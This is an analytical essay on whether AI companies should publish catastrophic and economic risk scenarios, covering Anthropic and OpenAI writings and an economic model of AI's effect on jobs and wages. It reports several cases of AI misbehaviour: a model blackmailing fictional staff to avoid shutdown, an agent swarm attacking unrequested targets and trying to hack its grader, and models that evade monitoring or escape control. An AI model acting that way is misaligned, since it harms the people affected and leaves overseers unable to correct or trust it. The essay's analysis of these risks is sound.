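# Should AI Developers Publish Catastrophic and Economic Risk Scenarios?

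## What counts as disclosing a risk scenario?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish accounts of how such systems could do great harm, from mass unemployment to human extinction. People disagree about whether the companies should publish these accounts. The disagreement is hard to follow without first defining what counts as such an account, because the companies also publish many other kinds of material about risk.

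It looks odd from outside when an AI developer publishes risk scenarios about its own technology. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The post also describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work, and a future in which people lose control of the result. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was then worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public. Tom's Hardware added that only weeks earlier the company had called its Mythos model too powerful for public release.

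Fortune also describes Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause, which overstates its position. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of a pause, and they expect that Anthropic would slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argue that if one company stopped alone, it would mostly change which company leads. That may explain why a worried company keeps building, but not why it should make its worries public.

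Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has published its concerns about recursive self-improvement, in December 2025. Other main developers include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think attempts to slow it do harm, while safety advocates want more caution. Both groups include techno-optimists, who see technology as the main source of human welfare. The two sides are probably closer than their labels suggest, since the blogger Zvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers of a letter on pacing AI want progress at least as fast as their opponents do, short of a runaway.

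### Scenarios and forecasts

A risk scenario describes a course of events that ends in harm, with stated assumptions, whether or not anyone thinks those events are likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, given as an expectation or with a probability. For example, "If AI learns to do most office work and firms adopt it quickly, many office workers will lose their jobs" is the outline of a scenario, while "One office worker in ten will be out of work by 2030" is a forecast.

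*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by economists at Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), calls its scenarios "not predictions" and attaches no probabilities to them. Most published warnings mix scenarios with forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents disaster scenarios and writes that he does not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" with anything in the essay. But he also forecasts a timetable. He sees "a very strong chance" that within a few years someone will build what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

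Favaro and Clark also mix the two. They sketch three futures and doubt the one in which progress stalls. They think AI development is probably heading for a stage at which machines do most of the work and people still set the direction. They call full self-improvement, in which people might lose control, only "plausible", so they give readers the least guidance about how likely the worst of the three futures is.

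Requiring stated assumptions excludes many claims about AI risk. "AI could kill us all" names a harm but doesn't explain how it would happen. Favaro and Clark do explain, in about a sentence: today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, these faults compound as models build their successors, and people understand the models less and less until they lose control of them. This account is thin, but it is a scenario, and a critic can dispute any step in it.

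It is less clear how unlikely a scenario's assumptions are allowed to be. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed its economic scenarios thought the most extreme one was really a thought experiment. This objection does not disqualify the scenario, since a scenario needs no probability, but it is a good reason not to plan around it.

### Catastrophic and economic harm

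Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large-scale damage, and lawmakers and companies set their own thresholds for it. Under California's SB 53, a single incident reaches the threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it does over $1 billion of damage to property (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

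OpenAI uses two different thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the first threshold.

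An economic risk scenario ends in lost jobs, lower wages, concentrated income or financial disruption. Under California's law, a scenario is catastrophic only if it involves deaths, injuries or property damage, and only where a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Job losses alone don't qualify, however large. Amodei lists economic disruption separately from hostile AI and from misuse, and Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model. A company could therefore publish at length about unemployment without discussing extinction, or the reverse.

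### What else companies disclose

Scenario disclosure is a company's deliberate publication of a risk scenario about its own technology. At least six other kinds of document also give, or could give, someone outside the company information about the risks and effects of its models.

| Form | What it describes | Who reads it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario disclosure | A possible future | The public, lawmakers, investors | The assumptions, in part; the rest has to wait for events |
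| System card | The present: one model's test results, known risks and safeguards | Customers, researchers, regulators | Partly; people with access to the model can repeat some tests |
| Safety framework | Present rules for possible future capabilities | Researchers, regulators | The wording, yes; whether the company obeys it, seldom |
| Incident report | The past | Regulators, sometimes the public | Yes, if investigators get the records |
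| Usage statistics | The recent past and the present | Economists, journalists, lawmakers | Hardly; the company holds the data |
| Internal-deployment report | The present: models at work inside the company | Regulators and auditors in detail, the public in summary | Only with access that the company grants |
| Private report to a regulator | The present, sometimes possible futures | The regulator | The regulator can ask questions; the public cannot |

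Developers publish a system card when they release a model. California lets them use it to meet the state's reporting rules, and a large developer that does so must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Repeating the tests is difficult. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the complex tests of autonomous coding and research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power.

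A safety framework sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The standard is harsh, since nuclear operators have had decades to write their rules, and the scores measure what companies put on paper, which may be better or worse than what they do. These limits don't undermine the main complaint, which is that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

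Reports on models used inside the company have no standard form yet. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards surround them and who oversees them. Developers would report, for instance, whether the models typically run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to trusted third parties. Such access can reveal problems. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

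Much of *When AI builds itself* is a report of this kind. Drawing on Anthropic's own records, Favaro and Clark give the 80% figure, success rates on coding tasks (as judged by Claude itself), and a poll of 130 research staff, whose median guess was that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. They concede that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain, and that the real gain in March was probably somewhat lower than staff guessed. The scenarios come later and rest only partly on these numbers, so a reader could believe every figure and still reject the scenarios.

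Usage statistics describe what a developer's customers do. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, measures how people currently use AI across the economy. Since the index launched, Anthropic has seen users hand over whole tasks to Claude more often and collaborate with it less. The company also expects this trend to accelerate, which is a forecast rather than a usage statistic.

An incident report looks back at something that went wrong. In California developers send reports of the gravest incidents to a state office, along with confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the public records law covers neither. The European Union's code of practice goes further. According to the law firm BCLP, it calls for scenarios of systemic risk, and it has signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market. A company may thus have written a scenario,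 and shown a regulator some of the analysis around it, without disclosing anything to the public. (Companies with public shareholders also list risk factors, meaning things that could cost investors money, but a list of that sort need not describe a course of events.)

### Why the difference matters

Someone who doubts a test result can try to rerun the test, and someone who doubts an account of an incident can ask for the logs. A scenario can't be rerun, but readers can examine its assumptions, and outsiders can check a few of them. For example, Favaro and Clark rely heavily on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures independently. They also assume that AI will acquire the judgement to choose its own research problems, which they admit is "genuinely unclear". Readers who doubt an assumption like that have to wait to see whether it holds.

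Waiting may not show whether a scenario was right, either. Anton Korinek told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities grow and spread. But Anthropic's economists also say that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals, and that their scenarios diverge sharply only near 2030. A loss-of-control scenario is even harder to check. If the disaster never comes, the scenario may have been far-fetched, or people may have heeded the warning, and without a stated probability readers have no forecast to score. This seems to be the main weakness of scenarios as a form of transparency, and it makes their value depend almost entirely on how well the author states the assumptions.

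A company can publish many frameworks and system cards without disclosing its risk scenarios. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it develops "risk scenarios and threat models" and estimates how severe and how probable the harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would be. It then publishes a set of capability tiers. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and evades monitoring so well that nobody can reliably detect it. OpenAI does not say what such a model would do next or who would get hurt, and its account of the tiers omits the probability estimates. It may have good reasons for leaving things out, since nobody should publish a worked-out biological attack.

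### Four hard cases

In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Clark, who is also a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that AI will get "really, really good" but will make its way into the economy "more slowly". This is a forecast, and a slightly awkward one, since his colleagues refused to attach probabilities to their economic scenarios. A chief executive's one-line prediction of mass unemployment would also be a forecast, but it would count as scenario disclosure, in any medium, if the executive laid out the steps and assumptions behind it. Amodei published his essay on a personal website, but he runs the company and writes about "our researchers", so it would be strange to treat the essay as purely personal.

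An employee's personal blog post is not scenario disclosure, even if it reveals more than anything on the company's own site, because the company did not decide to publish it. Disclaimers are a poor guide to what counts. In *Transformative AI*, a talk to the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) said that the views were his own. The economic paper he wrote with colleagues carries much the same disclaimer, but the Anthropic Institute issued it as a working paper and the company built a public website around it, so the paper counts as disclosure and the talk does not. The anonymous staff remarks in *When AI builds itself* also count, though a note calls them individual views, because Anthropic chose to print them.

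A warning released with a product tends to combine a claim about what a model has already done with a scenario of what could follow. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, a claim that the people who maintain the software can confirm or deny. An account of what criminals would do with such a model, and what would break as a result, is a scenario. The link to a product gives readers reason to suspect the developer's motives, but it does not change what kind of document the warning is.

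Outsiders also write scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, a narrative of very fast AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. It is a risk scenario under any definition, but no company disclosed it. Korinek and colleagues cite it as one of the benchmarks for their most extreme case, without adopting it as their own. A company that republished such a story as its own account of where its products might lead would be disclosing a scenario. But this would add little unless the company included information that the original writers could not get, such as the internal figures that Favaro and Clark released.

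## What have AI companies said about catastrophe?

Founders of the leading AI companies warned of catastrophe before they had products to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei traces his work on AI's risks to 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. The warnings have since become much longer and more technical, but most of the added detail concerns what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. The companies have written far less about how a disaster would unfold.

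### From one sentence to 20,000 words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of three competing developers also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic.

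The statement contains no scenario for how or when extinction would happen, and no estimate of how likely it is. This was deliberate. The researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence rather than a longer letter because more people could agree on it. The organisers also wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks, and they hoped to make it easier. The statement is good evidence that the signatories were worried, but sceptics can't use it to assess whether the worry was justified.

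In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear as a new country in about 2027. He lists five things a national security adviser should fear: the country might turn hostile, terrorists might hire its citizens, a dictator or a company might use it to seize power, it might wreck the economy, and the speed of change alone might destabilise the world. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January and recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

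He develops these fears very unevenly, and his fullest account concerns biological weapons. Amodei argues that we are protected at present because the same person seldom has both the skill and the desire to release a plague. A model that coached an average person through the work for weeks or months would remove that protection. He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. He concedes that disturbed loners may lack the patience for such a project or may not want a weapon that could infect them. He doubts that attacks would follow as soon as they became possible, but over several years he sees a serious risk of one that could kill millions. This account is clearly a scenario because it has a course of events, a mechanism and some evidence, although it leaves out the technical steps and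 gives no probability.

He declines to do the same for hostile AI, writing, "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens." He argues that models behave unpredictably, that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that the stakes rise as models become more capable. He offers a few sketches, such as a model that decides to exterminate people because they eat animals, or one that believes it is playing a video game. He also cites laboratory experiments, including one in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown.

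Amodei has a decent reason for his reluctance. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. But his story gives no steps for a critic to dispute, and outsiders need such steps more for this risk than for any other.

Some critics think the essay is too mild. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than he is and discourages people from speaking plainly about extinction. The complaint is only partly fair. Amodei does call some of these more worried people "quasi-religious" without naming them, but he also explains at some length their main argument, that training will teach AI systems to seek power, before rejecting it.

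### The evidence in *When AI builds itself*

In May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its own work and what recursive self-improvement might mean, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, followed in June. In the worst of its three futures, the supply of computing power sets the pace of progress, people mostly check the results, and the self-improving model could come to dominate the economy. Favaro and Clark think the middle future is the most likely, but they see dangers there too, since governments could watch whole populations and propagandists could tailor their manipulation to each person.

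They give no date for a loss of control, but they do report the length of the software tasks that Claude can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. It rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. If this trend holds, they expect that in 2027 AI will manage tasks that take a person weeks. Readers can't derive the date of a catastrophe from this forecast, because it is about useful work.

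The best evidence in the post concerns research. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

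Full self-improvement would require judgement, and the evidence on that is weaker. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview made the better suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that figure, though it did so in a footnote.

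Nearly all of this evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. Almost no data supports the next claim, that faults in today's models could compound until people lose control. Favaro and Clark don't show whether such faults have grown or shrunk from one generation of Claude to the next. They admit they are least certain about this, and allow that very capable models might solve the problem themselves or have the wisdom to stop.

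In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the sceptic Giansiracusa similarly argues that more AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful, and he doesn't see cause for concern. That seems too relaxed given the research results, but he is right that a productivity figure is not evidence of danger.

### A botnet within a year

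By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI. Second, he cites the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

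Amodei then imagines a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities. He worries that 6 to 12 months later, between March and September 2027, it could be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and control them as a botnet. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and expects the damage to grow if safeguards don't improve. This is Anthropic's most specific warning about hostile AI, because it includes an event, a cause, a date and a size, and starts from a real incident.

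Amodei's account still has large gaps. Where he sets out the worry, he doesn't explain why agents seeking a good grade would try to control the whole internet, how they would keep control once defenders responded, or how he arrived at the damage figure. He doesn't give a probability either. The date is also less firm than it looks. It applies only to what a swarm could do, so he may still have been right if no botnet has appeared by the autumn of 2027. Evaluators could check the claim sooner by running a swarm on a simulated network and seeing how far it spreads.

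The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. The first is the most relevant to disclosure. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic also chooses what to include in its scenarios and what to leave out.

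Amodei's view of the remedy has changed faster than his view of the danger. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that the industry must slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest being a full pause. By November, in Part 2, Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. A close reader of the essays would know that he had become more alarmed, but might not be able to say by how much.

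Part 2 also helps to explain why Amodei gives no odds of disaster. He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He is right, but he could still estimate the risk if companies carry on at their present speed, and again if they slow down. A lawmaker deciding whether to limit the pace of AI development would want both estimates.

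### A fuller story from an OpenAI researcher

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the personal blog Windows on Theory, gives the most complete account of how things could go wrong. Boaz Barak, who wrote it, is a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard and says he speaks for neither. The post therefore isn't scenario disclosure by OpenAI, but it shows what a company could publish.

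Barak sorts bad outcomes into five kinds. In the first three, people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, people lose control of AI, or a small group of people uses it to take power. In the fourth, authoritarian countries gain the upper hand over democracies. He calls the fifth a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

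His example begins with heavy job losses, which people blame on AI. Public opinion sours, the construction of data centres slows, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bars the public from all new models, so only the developers and the security services have the best ones. China starts its own secret programme. Each side fears the other, as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb, until one believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

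A chain of events that long is unlikely to happen as written. Barak calls it only a rough outline and attaches no probabilities to the steps. But readers can argue with each step, and the story shows how a response to one danger can create another. The government's ban, meant to keep AI from terrorists, sets off the secret race. Amodei acknowledges such tensions in general terms, but a story makes it much easier to see where a policy might backfire.

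The two men also disagree about the facts. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, although attackers may benefit first, so his view doesn't rule out Amodei's botnet. He also thinks today's models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or go too far in pursuing it but don't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this view. Trying to hack the grader is a familiar way to cheat, but Amodei says the swarm also attacked targets unrelated to its task.

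Barak treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously as AI systems help build their successors. He finds it hard to believe that it will stay exactly level, so he expects it to either grow or shrink. He is optimistic that developers can shrink it with enough effort and investment, but he doesn't claim to know that they will. This is close to what Favaro and Clark fear, but Barak's version has the advantage that outsiders can use it to make a specific request of the companies, which is to measure misalignment from one model to the next.

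### What the staff believe

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before Amodei's September essay. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who express this fear in private choose milder words for the press.

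Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the belief. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

It is odd that the public learned this number from a senior employee's reply on social media, when Anthropic's long texts on catastrophe contain pages of measurements and no estimate of the chance of extinction. The number is one person's guess, and Hubinger doesn't explain in his reply how he arrived at it, but it conveys the scale of his worry better than phrases such as "serious risk" do. He also doesn't confirm Coxon's other claim, that executives soften their views in public. If they do, the published warnings understate what those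 executives believe, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Coxon's own posts express general alarm more than they describe a scenario. He lists abilities he expects future systems to have, such as hacking anything and acquiring real power and resources, but he doesn't connect them to anyone's death. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects later interviews in which he was more careful. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and might at worst do a lot of damage to infrastructure. But he also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That is only a few months after the period in which Amodei fears a botnet, but "out of control" is a much vaguer outcome.

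### How the companies differ

Anthropic has published more about catastrophe than its rivals have, at least in essays for the general public. OpenAI has also raised concerns about self-improvement, but it publishes capability tiers without the scenarios behind them. Coxon, who has worked at both companies, sees a more fundamental difference between them. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it and race anyway. This is one man's impression, and he had just quit one of the companies in protest when he gave it.

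The other companies have mostly endorsed warnings that someone else wrote. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support for Amodei's September essay. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Hassabis and Musk also didn't say in their replies whether Google DeepMind or xAI expects a botnet, an engineered plague or something else. Google DeepMind does have a safety framework that covers catastrophic misuse, which Barak lists alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

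Meta's leaders are not among the best-known signatories of 2023 or the supporters Alberto names. They may see less to warn about. Amodei believes that Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI models cannot turn dangerous unprompted. A company that shared this view would have no loss-of-control scenario to publish, but it would still have to consider misuse, since terrorists can misuse an obedient model.

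The heads of China's AI companies don't appear on either list. The Chinese response that Alberto quotes came from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation is some evidence about Chinese politics, but very little about what engineers at Chinese AI companies think could go wrong.

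## What have AI companies said about jobs and the economy?

AI companies' best-known warning about jobs came from Dario Amodei in a May 2025 interview with Axios. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He saw jobs at risk across technology, finance, law and consulting, and said AI companies and the government needed to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

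Unlike most of what Amodei has written about catastrophe, this forecast includes numbers that outsiders can compare with official statistics. But because he said only that the outcome "could" happen, readers can't tell whether he gives it a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the forecast won't be wrong if it doesn't happen.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI, and it saw a sharp tension between this finding and chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings. The tension is smaller than it looks because only the one-year version of Amodei's forecast has failed, and the five-year version runs until May 2030. Amodei had also begun to talk about jobs differently by July. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as "changing the narrative".

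In September McCrory and four other economists published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. It contains no forecasts, but readers can use its model to work out what would have to happen for unemployment to reach 10%.

### How the model works

Korinek and colleagues treat the American economy as a huge collection of tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and each contract review is an instance of that task. A person or capital, such as a machine or software in a data centre, performs each instance, whichever is cheaper. AI spreads one instance at a time, so at any moment some firms review their contracts with AI and others don't.

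The tasks combine into GDP with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This number measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change. At 0.5, if one task becomes 10% cheaper, people buy only about 5% more of it. If AI lets lawyers review contracts in 10% less time, demand for reviews rises by only about 5%, so the economy needs about 5% fewer hours of lawyers' work on contracts. With an elasticity of 1, those hours would stay about the same, and above 1 they would rise.

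An elasticity below 1 also means that cheap contract reviews can't make up for a shortage of electricians. Work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck, and its price rises. Korinek and colleagues take the value of 0.5 from earlier research and acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Their choice matters because it helps determine whether office jobs shrink in their model.

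Five inputs describe AI itself, and the three scenarios give them different values for 2030.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of those tasks' instances that people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain: rise in productivity on each such instance | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
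| Automation: share of AI's work that it does in place of a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people, per 100 tasks automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Korinek and colleagues used data to help set the starting points. They put AI's present reach at 14% of tasks, based on how people use Claude at work, and adoption at 10%, after looking at a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. The values for 2030 are assumptions, though they try to tie them to evidence. For example, the modest scenario's 50% comes from the finding that about half of the conversations in Claude's chat product already look like automation.

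Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of all work that people or firms do with AI. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. Multiplying that share by the gain (57%, or 0.45 as a logarithm) and by labour's 60% share of income gives the rise in the economy's overall productivity, which is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, mostly because firms add machines and computing power to do the automated work.

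This sum doesn't include the automation share. An automated contract review adds as much to productivity as one a lawyer does with AI's help, but when AI replaces the lawyer, the whole fee goes to whoever owns the capital, even if the client saves very little.

### Slow capital and slow job searches

In standard economic models, this shift towards capital doesn't hurt workers in general over the long run. High returns lead investors to build more capital until returns fall back to normal, and the gains end up in wages. But there isn't enough time for this to happen by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the rent that capital earns. Under that assumption, capital stays scarce for years, and its owners keep part of the gains.

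The economists acknowledge that they haven't measured this figure of 3, and their wage results depend heavily on it. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. If the figure were 1, the average wage would end up 9.2% lower. In the substantial scenario, the same change would turn a 2.1% gain into a 1.6% loss.

Their choice is somewhat optimistic, because five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower number. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing power, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic presents rising average wages in all three scenarios as one of its main findings on its public website, without mentioning that a slower supply of capital would reverse that finding.

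The last part of the model concerns people who lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who hold 62% of jobs. Everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, does work that AI doesn't do in the model. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers, while demand for other workers rises as the economy grows richer.

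In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job moves from one group to the other. Korinek and colleagues expect this to become even harder when many people try it at once, so they assume that searching for a job outside one's own group is about half as effective as normal in the substantial scenario and about a quarter as effective in the extreme one.

People also lose their jobs because wages fall slowly. Firms would keep everybody if cognitive pay dropped at once to a low enough level, but the economists assume that pay closes half of the gap to that level each year. The results of the extreme scenario depend heavily on this assumption. With fully flexible wages, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. With very rigid wages, cognitive pay would be slightly higher than without AI, and 24% would be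 unemployed. The model is therefore a fair guide to the total harm to cognitive workers, but a much weaker guide to whether they would suffer pay cuts or job losses.

### Three versions of 2030

The table gives results for the start of 2030. "Without AI" means an economy that carries on growing at 2% a year.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
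| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
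| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice. By 2030, it adds about as much to GDP as ten extra months of ordinary growth. The substantial scenario is milder for jobs than you would expect from its name, but in four years it shifts four percentage points of national income from labour to capital, only slightly less than American workers lost in the four decades after 1980.

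The extreme scenario has no precedent. Its GDP growth is more than three times the 4.7% peak reached during the dot-com boom, and its unemployment is higher than the annual peak of just under 10% after the global financial crisis.

In the extreme scenario, practically all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Suppose GDP without AI is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4. Workers receive 45.2% of it, or 59.8, almost the same as without AI. Owners receive the other 54.8%, or 72.6, so income from capital rises by about 81% (1.324 × 0.548 / 0.40 = 1.81).

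Although the total for workers is flat, cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, because fewer of them have jobs and each job pays less, while everyone else gains nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up cognitive workers' losses and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. The transfer would be roughly as large as America's public pensions (Social Security) and health insurance for the elderly (Medicare) combined. The economists note that governments have never made transfers this large in response to a new technology, and that compensation for past shocks, such as competition from Chinese imports, mostly did not happen on its own.

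The extreme scenario produces enough wealth to compensate the people who lose out. A footnote in the paper describes an arguably worse case, in which AI spreads only as fast as in the substantial scenario but automates as much and creates as few new tasks as in the extreme one. Displaced workers also find it as hard to change occupation as in the extreme scenario, and capital is slow to arrive. GDP is then 7.2% higher, yet total labour income falls, and protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84% of the gains. Every input lies within the ranges the economists consider. A government would find this much harder to fix because there is little left over to share. Unfortunately, Anthropic did not make it a fourth scenario.

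### What Americans expect

Anthropic had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026 so that it could compare the scenarios with public opinion. The questions covered when AI will match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

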